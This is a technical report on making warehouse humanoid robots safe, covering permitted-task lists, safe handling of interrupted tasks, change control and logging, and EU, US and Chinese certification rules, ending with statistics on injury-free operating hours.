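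With the penalties in the table, the robot would act on an instruction that had a 5% chance of being unsafe. A warehouse could raise the penalty for unsafe execution from 20 to 1,000, and the robot would then need to be 99.9% sure that an instruction was safe before acting on it. But 432 examples are too few to show that a probability estimate is accurate to a tenth of a percentage point. CATWAY is therefore more useful for deciding when to ask than for keeping dangerous tasks out, which the fixed list should do.

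### A permitted task done badly

A task list limits what people can get the robot to do, but not how well the robot does it. A VLA that receives the approved instruction for "carry tote" may still swing the tote into a shelf. Fan and colleagues found frequent unsafe behaviour even among models that nearly always succeed. *SafeManip* (2026) checked seven robot models against rules about events over time, such as not touching a clean surface with a contaminated tool, and also found violations in successful runs.

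The limits in an entry therefore have to apply while the robot moves. The safety channel can enforce limits on speed and distance from people, but detecting that the tote is tilting or that the robot has picked up the wrong one is harder. Quartey describes a method called PACTS, in which a learned skill predicts both its movements and their effects. Software can use these predictions to follow the robot's progress and plan again if something goes wrong. Because the predictions come from the same skill that controls the movement, a safety case would need separate evidence, such as readings from a weight sensor on the shelf.

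### Unfinished tasks

A robot can easily refuse a request while it is standing still with empty hands, but if a supervisor cancels a trip halfway down the aisle, the humanoid is still holding 15 kg. Tsai and colleagues argue in their October 2026 paper on household robots that a safety obligation has to continue after the task that created it ends. A robot that stops a delivery still has to put the load down safely. They use the term "safe noncompletion" for a task that fails without anyone getting hurt.

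SafeGate's monitor shows why this needs planning. When it detects a violation, it halts the robot and rejects all further actions, so the planner can't override it. A humanoid carrying a tote would then be unable to set the tote down. It would have to stand there, using power to balance and hold the load, until somebody came to help.

Each entry on the list should therefore include a safe way to end the task partway through. For "carry tote", engineers could mark a set-down spot every few metres along the aisle and test the robot's approach to each with a full load. The way the robot stops may also have to suit the load, as with the bowl of soup. Tsai and colleagues cite an experiment in which a robot arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 seconds and spilled it. When the controller took the liquid into account, the arm took 0.87 seconds to stop and tilted the water by 5 degrees instead of 22.

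Temporal rules can keep track of unfinished work. In one of the Spot tasks, the robot put a book on a shelf and tried to end the task, but the Safety Chip blocked it because another rule required it to deliver mail. A humanoid's rules need to distinguish finishing a task from making a protective stop. A rule may prevent the robot from finishing while it holds a tote, but must never delay a stop. After the stop, the robot should still be required to set down the tote, even if it has restarted.

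Designers also need to decide what evidence ends an obligation. Tsai and colleagues imagine a robot that wipes up paint, is interrupted while rinsing the cloth, and later has to wipe a light-coloured chair. A record marked "cleaned" may only mean that the robot started cleaning. They suggest attaching each restriction to a particular object and keeping it until a new observation or an authorised person shows that it no longer applies. If a tote leaks in aisle 3, the aisle should stay closed until somebody has inspected the floor, even if the robot has completed its "mop" task.

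### Is a short list worth a general-purpose robot?

Companies buy humanoids because they can do many things, and a short list of permitted tasks wastes that ability if the robot will only ever carry totes. A wheeled robot with an arm could do much of the same work, and it doesn't fall over when it stops. Strict lists are also annoying to use. Derner cites a user study in which people preferred a robot that tried something to one that refused, so managers can expect pressure to loosen the rules.

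But a list restricts only some kinds of generality. The foundation model can still understand hundreds of ways to ask for the same trip, and recognise a tote that is turned sideways or half hidden. The company can add tasks after engineers have analysed them, without buying another machine. The robot can also combine skills. Quartey points out that a planner that knows each skill's conditions and effects can handle many goals that nobody programmed individually. Even a list of 14 skills may therefore allow a wide range of work.

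That flexibility brings back the problem of sequences, which Quartey's approach doesn't remove. A proof that a plan satisfies its constraints depends on how accurately the request was translated, how accurately the robot perceives the scene and how accurately each skill is modeled. Prepared skills with bounded parameters are the sensible starting point for the warehouse, because the work is repetitive and engineers can examine every kind of trip. Engineers could later allow free combinations of skills whose effects don't build up.

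The complaint is much stronger for robots in homes. People would want help with hundreds of tasks, many of them only once, and no engineer will analyse each one. A list short enough to check would leave out much of what they bought the robot for, and lengthening it enough to satisfy them would bring back most of the hazards it was meant to exclude.

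## What must be recorded and approved again when instructions or software change?

A warehouse robot assessed in January may behave differently by June, even if nobody touches its hardware. For example, the supplier might release a new foundation model, a manager might add a type of tote, somebody might move a rack, or a technician might adjust a speed limit. Each change may be harmless, but the evidence in the safety case still describes the robot as it was in January.

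Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, an independent body certifies a type of machine after examining its documentation and a representative specimen. If the manufacturer later makes a change that may affect compliance, it must tell that body and obtain an addition to the certificate. The certificate expires after at most five years, even if nothing changes.

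What the assessor examines is a configuration. For the warehouse robot it has at least seven parts.

| Part | What the record has to identify | A change that is easy to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | The full text that the model receives before every request | A manager adds "work faster before 4 p.m." |
| Foundation model | Its version and settings, and where it runs | The supplier updates a hosted model but keeps its name |
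| Task list | Every skill and its limits | Somebody raises the load limit from 15 to 18 kg |
| Zone map | Boundaries, area limits and the date of the map | The robot rescans an aisle and a boundary shifts |
| Safety software | The version and settings of the person detector and stop logic | A technician restores old settings after a repair |
| Body and tools | Hands, sensors, motors and battery | A replacement camera points slightly lower |
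| Site layout | Racks, floor, lighting and usual foot traffic | A longer rack creates a blind corner |

Engineers can give the whole set one number, such as configuration 12, and store a checksum of every digital part. If a file changes without approval, the checksum no longer matches and the robot doesn't start. A checksum can't detect a moved rack, so somebody has to inspect the site. The owner also can't compute a checksum for a model on a supplier's server, so the owner should run the model locally or have a contract that fixes the version.

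### Requests and changes

A request within the envelope needs only a log entry, but a change to the envelope needs approval first. "Take tote 214 from aisle 3 to the conveyor" is a request, while "You can carry 18 kg from now on" is a change, even if the same supervisor says both.

If the model retains conversations between tasks, a supervisor could change its standing instructions without meaning to, for example by saying "always start at the conveyor end". The admission check would accept each later trip, but the robot might now reach the busiest part of the floor at the busiest hour. The simplest remedy is to clear the model's memory of conversations after each task, so that any lasting instruction has to go through change control.

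This problem is worse for robots that learn on the job. *We know how to build smarter robots* (Kolhar, 2026) describes robots that pause when uncertain, ask a person for a correction and build it into their future behaviour. Every correction creates a new version of the software. Kolhar, a test engineer at the humanoid maker Figure AI, wants engineers to test the updating mechanism separately from the robot's ability to recognise when it is uncertain. In the warehouse, it would be easier to collect the corrections and release them together as one new version that engineers have tested.

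Restrictions can take effect at once. A shift leader who sees a spill should be able to close an aisle without waiting for approval. But someone should review the closure that day, because closing two of the six aisles increases traffic in each of the other four by 50%.

### What a useful log record contains

The record below covers one trip. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends most of these fields.

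| Field | Example | What a reader can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 10:42:07.35, from a clock that all devices share | The order of events across the robot, cameras and doors |
| Configuration | Number 12, with its checksum | Which test results apply |
| Requester | Supervisor 31, handset 4 | Whether that person had the authority |
| Original words | "Take tote 214 from aisle 3 to the conveyor" | What the person asked for |
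| Interpretation | Carry tote, 214, aisle 3, conveyor | Whether the model misread the request |
| Conditions | Aisle empty, load 11 kg, battery 70% | Whether the inputs to the check were right |
| Decision | Admitted, all checks passed | Why the robot moved |
| Actions | The model's commands, and the commands that reached the motors | How often the safety channel had to intervene |
| Interventions | Protective stop at 10:42:51, person at 6.5 m | How close people come |
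| Outcome | Tote on conveyor at 10:44:20, hands empty | Whether the task ended safely |

The shared clock matters because a half-second difference between the robot's clock and the ceiling camera's could cause an investigator to misjudge the distance between the robot and an approaching person by 1.4 m.

The log should include refused requests, near misses, repeated attempts and tasks completed unsafely, as well as accidents. Text records are small, but one camera recording at 4 megabits per second for 16 hours produces about 29 GB a day. Keeping only the 30 seconds before and after each protective stop reduces that to about 3 GB, if there are six stops an hour.

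Records also need protection against alteration, since the people who run the robot may have reasons to change them after an accident. A common method is a hash chain, in which each new record includes a hash (a type of checksum) of the one before it. If somebody alters record 500, it no longer matches the hash in record 501.

Somebody with full control of the log could alter a record and recalculate every later hash, or delete the most recent records. To guard against this, the robot can send its latest hash every hour to an outside party, such as the insurer. A forger could then alter only the last hour of records without being detected. The robot should also write each record to permanent storage immediately, because investigators will want to examine any fall that cuts the power. These measures can't correct errors in the original entries, so if the camera missed a person, the preserved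 record will still show an empty aisle.

### Change control

A change to the envelope goes through seven steps.

1. **Propose.** Somebody writes down what will change, why, and which parts of the configuration it affects.
2. **Find the affected claims.** Engineers go through the safety case and mark every claim whose evidence or assumptions depend on those parts.
3. **Retest.** They repeat the tests behind the marked claims. A new task may need a new hazard analysis first.
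4. **Approve.** A named person accepts or rejects the change. It should not be the person who proposed it, or somebody whose bonus depends on the number of totes shipped.
5. **Release.** One robot receives the new configuration while it is sitting down with empty hands. It checks the supplier's digital signature before installing anything.
6. **Watch.** Staff compare stops, refusals and corrections with the figures for the old configuration before they update the other robots.
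7. **Roll back.** If the figures get worse, staff restore the whole previous configuration.

Rolling back the model but keeping the new task list creates a third configuration that nobody has tested. A rollback can also bring back a security flaw that the update had fixed, in which case it may be safer to take the robot out of service.

The signature check in the fifth step matters more when robots share what they learn. Kolhar warns that one compromised robot could pass manipulated updates to the rest of a fleet and recommends cryptographic checks on where each update came from.

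*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* suggests that minor changes need only targeted tests, while changes to the robot's body, physical authority, exposure to hazards or core behaviour need a renewed evaluation. Classifying a change depends on the second step, which takes much less work if the safety case already records which evidence supports which claim.

### Two changes to the warehouse robot

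A new version of the foundation model and a request to carry open containers of liquid affect different parts of the case.

| Claim | New model version | Open containers of liquid |
|---|---|---|
| Every command passes through the safety channel | Stands, after a repeat of the forbidden-command tests | Stands |
| The channel detects people early enough | Stands, if the case used the worst permitted conditions | Reopens if the robot has to brake more gently |
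| The robot can always reach a stable pose | Stands | Reopens, because the load moves and the floor may be wet |
| Faults rarely disable the channel | Stands | Reopens if liquid can reach the electronics |
| The robot starts only listed tasks | Stands, after a repeat of the admission tests | Reopens, because the list has a new entry |
| Every listed task is safe | Stands for prepared skills, reopens for a VLA | Reopens |
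| The robot refuses or asks when something unusual is wrong | Reopens | Reopens |

The physical claims still hold after the model update only if the safety channel is independent of the model. To check the semantic claims, engineers can replay 2,000 logged requests through both versions without moving the robot. If the versions fill in the form differently in 60 cases, people can read all 60. They might find that the new version corrects 50 old mistakes and makes 10 new ones. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns against releasing an update just because its average score improved. Here the 10 new mistakes matter more than the average, especially if one of them is reading "don't take tote 214 yet" as a request to take it.

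A replay of the log covers only requests people have already made, so engineers must also repeat the staged tests of unusual scenes, such as a smoking tote. If the model is a vision-language-action (VLA) model, the robot's movements may change too, so engineers must measure again how steadily it carries a full load.

The liquid needs much more work. It adds new hazards: people can slip on spills, the robot may slip too, and hot or corrosive contents can injure somebody the robot never touches. As with the bowl of soup, it also changes how the robot should stop. The humanoid takes 1.5 seconds to stop from 1.2 m/s. In a tote 0.6 m from front to back, this braking raises the liquid about 2.4 cm at the front edge, and the first slosh can reach roughly twice that height. If the liquid is 2 cm below the rim, every protective stop spills some of it in front of a person walking towards the robot.

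To keep the slosh under 2 cm, the robot must take 3.7 seconds to stop, which increases the distance at which it must stop for a person from 6.7 m to about 11.4 m. If the robot walks at 0.5 m/s instead, the same gentle braking takes 1.5 seconds and the distance is about 6.0 m, which fits within the existing protective field. The task list needs a new speed limit, a maximum fill level and a much stricter tilt limit. The current entry allows a tilt of 15 degrees, but this tote would spill at about 4 degrees even when standing still. Stopping to avoid hitting somebody must still take priority over keeping the liquid in the tote.

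After working through all this, the manager may decide to buy lids.

### Records and modifications under the Machinery Regulation

The Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an article from EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows workplace risks in Europe. The Regulation sets different retention periods for different records.

| Record | How long |
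|---|---|
| Technical documentation and declaration of conformity | At least 10 years after the machine goes on the market or into service |
| Log of interventions and of safety software versions uploaded after that point | Five years after each upload |
| Data on safety-related decisions by software-based safety systems, in machines with self-evolving behaviour | One year after collection |
| Evidence of changes to the installed software or its configuration | No period stated |

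These periods appear in the EUR-Lex consolidated text of 29 May 2026. That text has no legal effect of its own and predates an amendment in July, so a manufacturer should quote the Official Journal.

The requirements leave gaps for a robot like this one. The one-year rule covers decisions by the safety system, such as whether the detector saw a person, but not the foundation model's choice of route. The rule also applies only to machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic", which may exclude a robot whose model stays fixed between releases. The last row covers software installed on the machine, so it might not cover a model on a supplier's server. A company that keeps only the records the law requires might be unable to find out why its robot went into the wrong aisle.

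Other parts of the same annex come close to requiring envelope control. They prohibit changing settings or rules if the change could create a hazardous situation, even when the machine makes the change while learning. A self-evolving machine must not "perform actions beyond its defined task and movement space".

Whoever makes a "substantial modification" takes on the legal duties of a manufacturer for the affected machine, including a new conformity assessment. The exception is a non-professional who modifies a machine for their own use. The European Union defines such a modification as a physical or digital change, after the machine goes on the market or into service, that meets three conditions:

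- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- It requires either new guards or protective devices that involve modifying the safety control system, or further measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

A model update that the manufacturer planned does not meet the first condition. If the warehouse owner installs a different company's model, the change meets the first condition and perhaps the second, but probably not the third, because a model that makes worse semantic decisions doesn't necessarily require a new guard or better balance. The owner could therefore make the robot more dangerous without legally becoming its manufacturer, so the safety case needs a lower threshold than this definition for reopening its claims.

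Adding open liquid to what the robot carries could meet all three conditions if the owner does it without the manufacturer's involvement and has to connect a new sensor to the stop logic or do something to keep the robot upright with a sloshing load. Lowering the speed limit alone probably wouldn't qualify.

Record-keeping duties will grow. Under the July amendment, the European Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028 (Council of the European Union, 2026). These requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules on quality management, automatic logs, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents.

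### Safety cases that change with the evidence

A safety case can also become invalid even if nobody deliberately changes anything. For example, the robot's joints may wear, workers on a new shift may walk through the aisles more often, or winter light may make the detector less reliable. Lee and colleagues describe dynamic safety cases, which link claims to measurements from the system in operation so that engineers can see when the evidence no longer supports a claim.

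For each measurement, somebody has to decide in advance what value is too high, what happens then, how quickly, and who is responsible. For example, if the claim is that the robot sits down without falling 999 times in 1,000, one possible rule is to withdraw it after four falls in 1,000 stops. If the claim is true, four or more falls would happen by chance only about 2% of the time, so four would be good evidence that something has changed.

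But that rule lets a 66 kg robot fall near people three times before anyone has to act. It is better to act on earlier signs, such as extra steps to recover balance, weaker grasps, repeated replanning or more frequent interventions by the safety filter. These events happen often enough to reveal a trend within days, without anyone having to be hurt first.

Lee and colleagues also propose software that updates the safety case automatically when new test results arrive. That would keep the case current, but an assessor's approval of one version doesn't cover the next. A sensible compromise is to let the software tighten the robot's limits automatically in response to new data, for example by lowering its speed, but have a person decide whether to relax them. Otherwise, if several weeks pass without an incident, the software could gradually loosen the limits that prevented one.

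### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) partly addresses the problem of frequent updates by letting the maker of an AI medical device submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. The plan lists the intended changes, explains how the maker will develop and test each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can release changes that follow it without a new application. Congress wrote these plans into law in 2022, and the FDA finalised its guidance for AI software in December 2024.

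A plan for the warehouse robot might cover new versions of the same model with the same interface, if they pass a fixed set of tests. It might also cover new closed totes of similar size weighing at most 15 kg. It could not sensibly cover liquids, because nobody has analysed their hazards yet.

Under such plans, small losses can add up. If each update may score one percentage point lower than the last, ten updates can lower a refusal rate from 95% to 85%. Every version should therefore have to match the original score. The tests also lose value if the supplier trains on them, so the assessor should keep some private.

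European law offers less certainty. Under the Machinery Regulation, a change that the manufacturer planned isn't a substantial modification. But the regulation has no procedure like the FDA's, and even a planned change to a certified type needs additional approval if it may affect compliance. The AI Act exempts some changes to systems that keep learning if the provider specified them at the first assessment, but the Commission doesn't have to carry that exemption over to machinery.

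### What logs cannot do

Only the safety channel can stop the robot when it is about to walk into somebody. If it does hit someone, the log may help engineers prevent another collision.

Someone also has to read the logs. Reading 1,000 records a day at 30 seconds each takes more than eight hours. The site could instead have somebody read the records of every fall, override and complaint, along with a random sample of ordinary trips. Kolhar recommends tagging and reviewing every human intervention, because each may show where the robot's software is weak. Automatic alerts can help pick out records, but too many overwhelm the people who have to respond.

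The log records workers as well as the robot, including who asked for what, when they walked through an aisle and how long they stood at a shelf. A manager could easily use it to measure how fast people work. The Machinery Regulation requires the five-year and one-year logs "exclusively" for showing authorities that the machine complies, so it gives employers no basis for using them to rate staff.

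Misuse of the records would also damage the safety evidence, because workers who expect to be disciplined for triggering a protective stop may no longer report near misses, or may share one login so that nobody can trace a request. The site can reduce this risk by replacing names with codes, deleting video after a few weeks unless it is needed for an investigation, and agreeing with workers' representatives on who may link a code to a person.

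## Which rules apply, and who certifies these robots?

The rules for the warehouse humanoid depend on where it works. In the European Union, a manufacturer must show that a robot meets binding safety requirements before selling it. In the United States, no agency approves an industrial robot before sale, and the employer who uses it bears most of the duty for workplace safety. China is writing a large set of national standards for humanoids, at least some of which are voluntary.

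### The European Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) points out that recent delays to the EU's AI rules do not change this date. Robots that reached the market under the directive may stay on sale. Agility plans to ship Digit 5 in 2027, so the new rules would probably apply to units delivered in Europe.

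The Regulation covers powered assemblies of moving parts joined "for a specific application", including a machine that lacks only the software for an application the manufacturer foresees. Shipping a general-purpose humanoid without its task skills would therefore not take it outside the law, even though "a specific application" seems a poor fit for a robot whose buyer may choose the application later.

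Before selling the robot, the manufacturer assesses its risks, writes the technical documentation, completes a conformity assessment and signs a declaration accepting responsibility for the result. It can then add the CE mark. For most machines, the manufacturer does all of this itself. An independent assessor, called a notified body, must take part only for certain categories listed in Annex I of the Regulation. Humanoid robots are not among them, but some safety functions that use machine learning are.

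| Part of the warehouse robot | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Person detector with self-evolving, machine-learned behaviour, built into the robot | A notified body, for that system only |
| The same kind of detector, sold separately | A notified body |
| Conventional people scanner or safety controller, sold separately | Its manufacturer, if it follows harmonised standards that cover every relevant requirement, and otherwise a notified body |
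| Foundation model with no safety function | The robot's manufacturer, as part of the whole robot |
| The humanoid as a whole | The robot's manufacturer |

The notified body can examine a representative specimen, approve and monitor the manufacturer's quality system, or examine each robot individually. In all three procedures, the body's identification number follows the CE mark. A buyer could mistake that number for approval of the whole humanoid even if the body examined only the person detector. Buyers should therefore ask to see what the certificate covers.

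### What counts as self-evolving?

The Regulation requires a notified body for machine-learned safety functions with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", but does not define this phrase. If it covers only systems that keep learning after sale, a person detector with fixed weights is exempt from the requirement. Intertek (2025), a testing company, argues that the phrase covers much more than many technologists assume.

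There is a good argument for a wide reading, although testing companies earn money from one. TR 5469 permits a detector to learn only before the robot enters service, so a narrow reading would leave the category almost empty if manufacturers follow that guidance. The argument for a narrow reading is that EU rules require manufacturers to assess hazards from a machine's "intended evolution" and mention a "learning phase", which suggests a machine that changes in use.

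The European Commission's guide to the Regulation might settle the question, but IBF Solutions describes the available chapters as drafts that may still change. Until the guide is final, a humanoid maker should plan for assessment by a notified body, because discovering the need late could delay robots it has already built.

### The defined task and movement space

Annex III of the Regulation contains the safety requirements. If a machine has self-evolving behaviour and works with varying levels of autonomy, its control system must not make it "perform actions beyond its defined task and movement space". The 2024 and 2026 amendments did not change this wording from the original 2023 text. The table lists this requirement and others from the annex beside the parts of the envelope.

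| Requirement in the Machinery Regulation | Matching part of the envelope |
|---|---|
| No actions beyond the defined movement space | Fixed boundaries and area limits |
| No actions beyond the defined task | Task list and admission check |
| An enclosed zone with guards or protective devices, sensors that detect people and obstacles, or both | Barriers around the site and the protective field around the robot |
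| Instructions that describe intended travel, working areas and danger zones | Zone map |
| No changes to settings or rules that could create a hazardous situation | Change control |
| Correction of the machine possible at all times | Rollback, or taking the robot out of service |

The duty applies to the design of the control system, so the robot itself has to block other tasks. A line in the manual telling staff not to request them would not be enough.

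The Regulation doesn't specify how narrowly the manufacturer must define the task. A definition such as "general warehouse work" would rule out almost nothing. But the manufacturer must assess the risks of the whole intended use and any foreseeable misuse, so a broad definition requires far more evidence.

### The AI Act's timetable for machinery

The high-risk rules in the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, were due to apply to machinery alongside the Machinery Regulation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this on 27 July 2026. Most of the Act's high-risk duties no longer apply directly to AI in machinery. Instead, the Commission must write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP therefore calls the Machinery Regulation the primary framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine.

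Those requirements must apply by 2 August 2028, and A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) advises manufacturers to plan around that date. For about eighteen months from January 2027, humanoid makers may have only the Regulation's existing rules to follow.

The later requirements could also arrive at short notice. The European Parliament and the Council have two months to object to them and can add another two. To be sure of meeting the deadline, the Commission would have to adopt its text by about the start of April 2028, which could leave manufacturers only four months with the final wording. In the meantime, following harmonised standards written for the AI Act will count as evidence of meeting the new machinery requirements. However, the Omnibus cites late standards as a reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

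Manufacturers also have to work out which AI the requirements will cover. The European Union now defines a safety component as one that is meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure endangers them. The person detector clearly qualifies. The foundation model is harder to classify because AI intended solely for automation or convenience does not perform a safety function, but a model that fails by putting a swollen battery on the conveyor could still endanger people.

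Whether the model counts as high-risk may depend on the safety case. If the safety channel, the task list and the site's precautions keep the risk acceptable whatever the model does, the manufacturer can argue that the model is not a safety component. That argument fails if the case relies on the model to refuse a smoking tote. High-risk status also depends on whether the law requires a third-party assessment. The Machinery Regulation requires one only for self-evolving safety systems, which gives the manufacturer another reason to treat the model as outside the high-risk rules. No authority has yet confirmed that reading.

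### Selling a humanoid without a harmonised standard

A harmonised standard is a European standard that the Commission has requested and listed in the EU's Official Journal. If a manufacturer follows it, authorities presume that the robot meets the legal requirements the standard covers. No such standard fully covers a walking humanoid. In September 2026, Le Fil Robotique summarised a trade-magazine guide and reported that ISO had published none of the five texts on humanoid and legged robots that the guide examined. ISO 25785-1, the draft for balancing robots, is the closest match.

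The manufacturer can still sell the robot, and the missing standard doesn't by itself force it to use a notified body for the whole machine. But it has to show directly that the robot meets Annex III, parts of which suit a walking machine badly:

- The robot must be stable enough not to fall, and a machine with an unstable shape needs anchorage. Nobody can bolt down a robot that has to walk.
- A power failure must not create a hazardous situation, and nothing the robot holds may fall. A humanoid whose joints go limp would drop both itself and the tote.
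- After a normal stop, the machine must cut the power to its actuators. The European Union exempts the travelling function from this rule, so the legs can apparently stay powered. The arms need a power cut or a stop that the robot monitors and maintains.

When current technology cannot fully meet a requirement, Annex III requires the machine to come as close as possible to the objective. This standard rises as technology improves. If a competitor's humanoid can sit down on reserve power after its battery fails, a manufacturer whose robot collapses will struggle to argue that it has done everything possible.

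A safety case can fill the gap by turning each requirement into a claim with its own evidence. For a power failure, the claim might be that the robot reaches the floor without hitting anyone or dropping its load on them. The evidence would include trials in which engineers cut the power while the robot is mid-stride and carrying the heaviest tote, and measurements showing that the reserve power lasts longer than the robot's slowest descent to the floor.

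Even a good safety case does not create a presumption of conformity, so an authority can examine the same evidence and disagree. The Commission could reduce this uncertainty by adopting common specifications, which have the same legal effect as harmonised standards. It may do so only under certain conditions, for example when the standards bodies refuse its request for a standard or miss the deadline, and no suitable standard is expected soon.

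The same humanoid could come under one standard when it carries totes in a warehouse and another when it guides customers round a shop, so a buyer has to settle the robot's job before asking which standards it meets. ISO 13482 covers personal care robots, and its new edition covers service robots more broadly. According to Le Fil Robotique, that edition had reached final approval in September 2026 but ISO had not yet published it. Even after publication, following it will create a legal presumption of conformity in the EU only once the Commission lists the European version in the Official Journal.

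### The United States

OSHA states on its *Robotics* page that it has no specific standards for the robotics industry. General rules still apply, including those on machine guarding and controlling hazardous energy during maintenance. Locking off the power to comply with the energy rule can make a standing humanoid fall, so a technician should first sit the robot down or support its weight. Some states run their own safety programmes, which must be at least as effective as the federal one and may be stricter.

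When no specific standard covers a hazard, OSHA can use the general duty clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, which requires employers to keep the workplace free from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. To enforce the clause, OSHA generally has to show that the hazard existed, that the employer or its industry recognised it, that it was likely to cause serious harm, and that the employer had a feasible way to reduce it.

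If the humanoid fell on a picker, the employer could hardly claim that nobody recognised the hazard, since the IEEE study group and the drafters of ISO 25785-1 have both described it. Reserving each aisle for either people or the robot would have been a feasible precaution. Voluntary standards can therefore matter in an enforcement case even though they are not regulations. OSHA lists several for robots, but its list still has the 2012 edition of the main American robot standard and omits R15.08, the one for industrial mobile robots.

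OSHA also recognises private laboratories that test and certify products. A recognised laboratory's mark means that the laboratory has certified the product to a named test standard and checks that the factory still makes it the same way. OSHA requires this certification mainly for electrical equipment. A mark on the humanoid's charger would be good evidence about electric shock and fire, but not about how the robot walks.

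A mark on the whole robot would cover more, but only what the test standard covers. It wouldn't show that the robot suits six particular picking aisles or that its foundation model interprets instructions sensibly. The employer should ask for the standard's number and the laboratory's report.

### China

China's market regulator has approved six national standards for humanoids, which take effect on 1 April 2027. Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes one standard that sets general rules and five that cover how a robot perceives its surroundings, how it decides and plans, how it controls its movements, how it carries out tasks, and the simulators engineers use to test it.

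None of the six names safety as its subject. The perception standard is a recommended standard for function and performance, meant to make products easier to compare. Meeting it could show that a robot perceives its surroundings well, but a safety case would also need evidence of how often the robot misses a person and whether a fault could stop it from reacting.

Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) describes a draft guideline from the industry ministry that sets this target for 2028 and was open for comment until 23 September 2026. The draft covers safety governance, ethical requirements and social-impact assessments, but Xinhua reports no limits on force, falls or stopping distance. It also proposes a unique identifier for each robot, which would help investigators trace a fault through a fleet. The ministry wants the capacity to deploy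 humanoids at a scale of 10,000 units by the end of 2026, so many may enter service before most of these standards exist.

### From developer to inspector to certifier

A robot maker that wants independent evidence, whether or not the law requires it, can pay for inspection and certification. NVIDIA runs an inspection laboratory for robots and self-driving vehicles that use its safety platform. ANAB, an American accreditation body, has accredited the laboratory under ISO/IEC 17020, the international standard for inspection bodies. Agility is using it for Digit, and the process has four steps:

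1. Agility builds its system for detecting people on NVIDIA's IGX Thor computer and Halos software.
2. The laboratory inspects Digit's safety software, AI components and cybersecurity against IEC 61508, ISO 13849 and TR 5469. It relies on earlier assessments of NVIDIA's own hardware and software.
3. If the inspection succeeds, the laboratory issues a certificate and a report.
4. Agility takes these to a separate certifier for the final certification. NVIDIA lists six, including TÜV Rheinland, TÜV SÜD and UL Solutions.

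This arrangement helps because NVIDIA's engineers know the platform better than outsiders do and may notice that a customer has connected a stop signal to the wrong processor or turned off a fault monitor. The certifier can then concentrate on what Agility has added, and a second robot maker doesn't have to pay for another examination of the same chip.

NVIDIA has a commercial interest in the products it inspects, because they help it sell computers. A strict inspection could delay a customer's launch or expose a weakness in the platform. NVIDIA also says that it leads the international work on IEC 61508 and TS 22440 and contributes to ISO 25785-1, so it helps write rules that its laboratory may later apply. Accreditation means that an outside body has checked the laboratory's competence and its procedures for staying impartial, but it doesn't remove the commercial interest.

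Final certification by another company is the main safeguard, and its value depends on how much the certifier checks for itself. NVIDIA promotes the process as a way for customers to avoid re-evaluating the platform from scratch. If the certifier accepts the earlier findings without reading them, any mistake in them will carry over into the final certificate. A careful certifier would read the underlying test records, repeat a sample of the tests, and add some new ones without telling NVIDIA or Agility in advance. It should pay most attention to the connections between platform and robot, for example by covering a camera and measuring how long Digit takes to reach a stable pose.

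Certifiers have a commercial interest too, since robot makers pay them and can choose among several. Their certificates cover only a stated scope, so a certificate for Digit's stop function wouldn't cover the warehouse's task list. An inspection by NVIDIA couldn't replace an assessment by a notified body where European law requires one.

### Voluntary standards or binding rules?

Peggy Johnson, Agility's chief executive, has urged American policymakers to favour voluntary standards and industry-led safety frameworks over binding regulation. Le Fil Robotique reports that she wants them to build on work under way at the standards bodies ISO and ASTM and at NIST, the US government's measurement institute. It adds that Agility has a commercial interest in shaping safety norms before regulators set them.

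Agility's position has some merit because detailed technical rules can become outdated. A law requiring every robot to cut its power in an emergency would have suited robot arms bolted in place, but it would make humanoids collapse. Companies also learn things from their own robots' falls that legislators don't know.

A voluntary standard binds only the companies that adopt it, and a cheaper competitor can leave out the tests. The warehouse pickers who work near the robots have no say in that choice. Voluntary standards can also be slow to change, as fourteen years separated the last two editions of ISO 10218. The most relevant standard for walking robots doesn't exist yet, so relying on voluntary standards for them now would mean relying on each manufacturer's judgement.

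The European approach avoids much of this conflict by making the safety objectives binding and leaving the technical methods to voluntary standards. That seems the better model for humanoids because it allows new ways of balancing and stopping while still requiring them to be safe. Its weakness is that it lets manufacturers assess the danger of a falling humanoid themselves.

The Commission can change this by adding walking robots to the categories that need a notified body. It would first have to find that they present a serious inherent risk. It would then need at least one further reason, such as a lack of harmonised standards or uncertainty about how to assess the risks of a new technology. Both appear to apply to walking humanoids. Serious risk may be harder to establish, because the Commission has to consider accident data, and few humanoids have yet worked close enough to people to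 produce any.

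## How much can tests and operating hours prove?

Agility's Digit humanoids have logged more than 65,000 operating hours at nine customer sites, according to *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC* (Crowe, 2026). That is about seven and a half years of one robot running day and night. The figure comes from the company, which published it while preparing to go public. GeekWire gave the same total when Agility announced its merger in June, and Claims Journal repeated it in September, so it is a round minimum and not a running count. GeekWire describes the hours as real-world operation "overall", which could include earlier trials, and it isn't clear whether time spent standing still counts.

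None of these reports gives an injury count, not even zero, so the calculation below assumes that Digit hurt nobody in that time.

### The rule of three

An injury-free record doesn't mean the injury rate is zero. A robot that injures someone once every 100,000 hours on average has a 52% chance of operating for 65,000 hours without injuring anyone.

If injuries happen independently and at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of having none in T hours is

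e^(−λT)

The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%. That happens when λT is almost exactly 3, which gives the rule of three:

upper bound = 3/T

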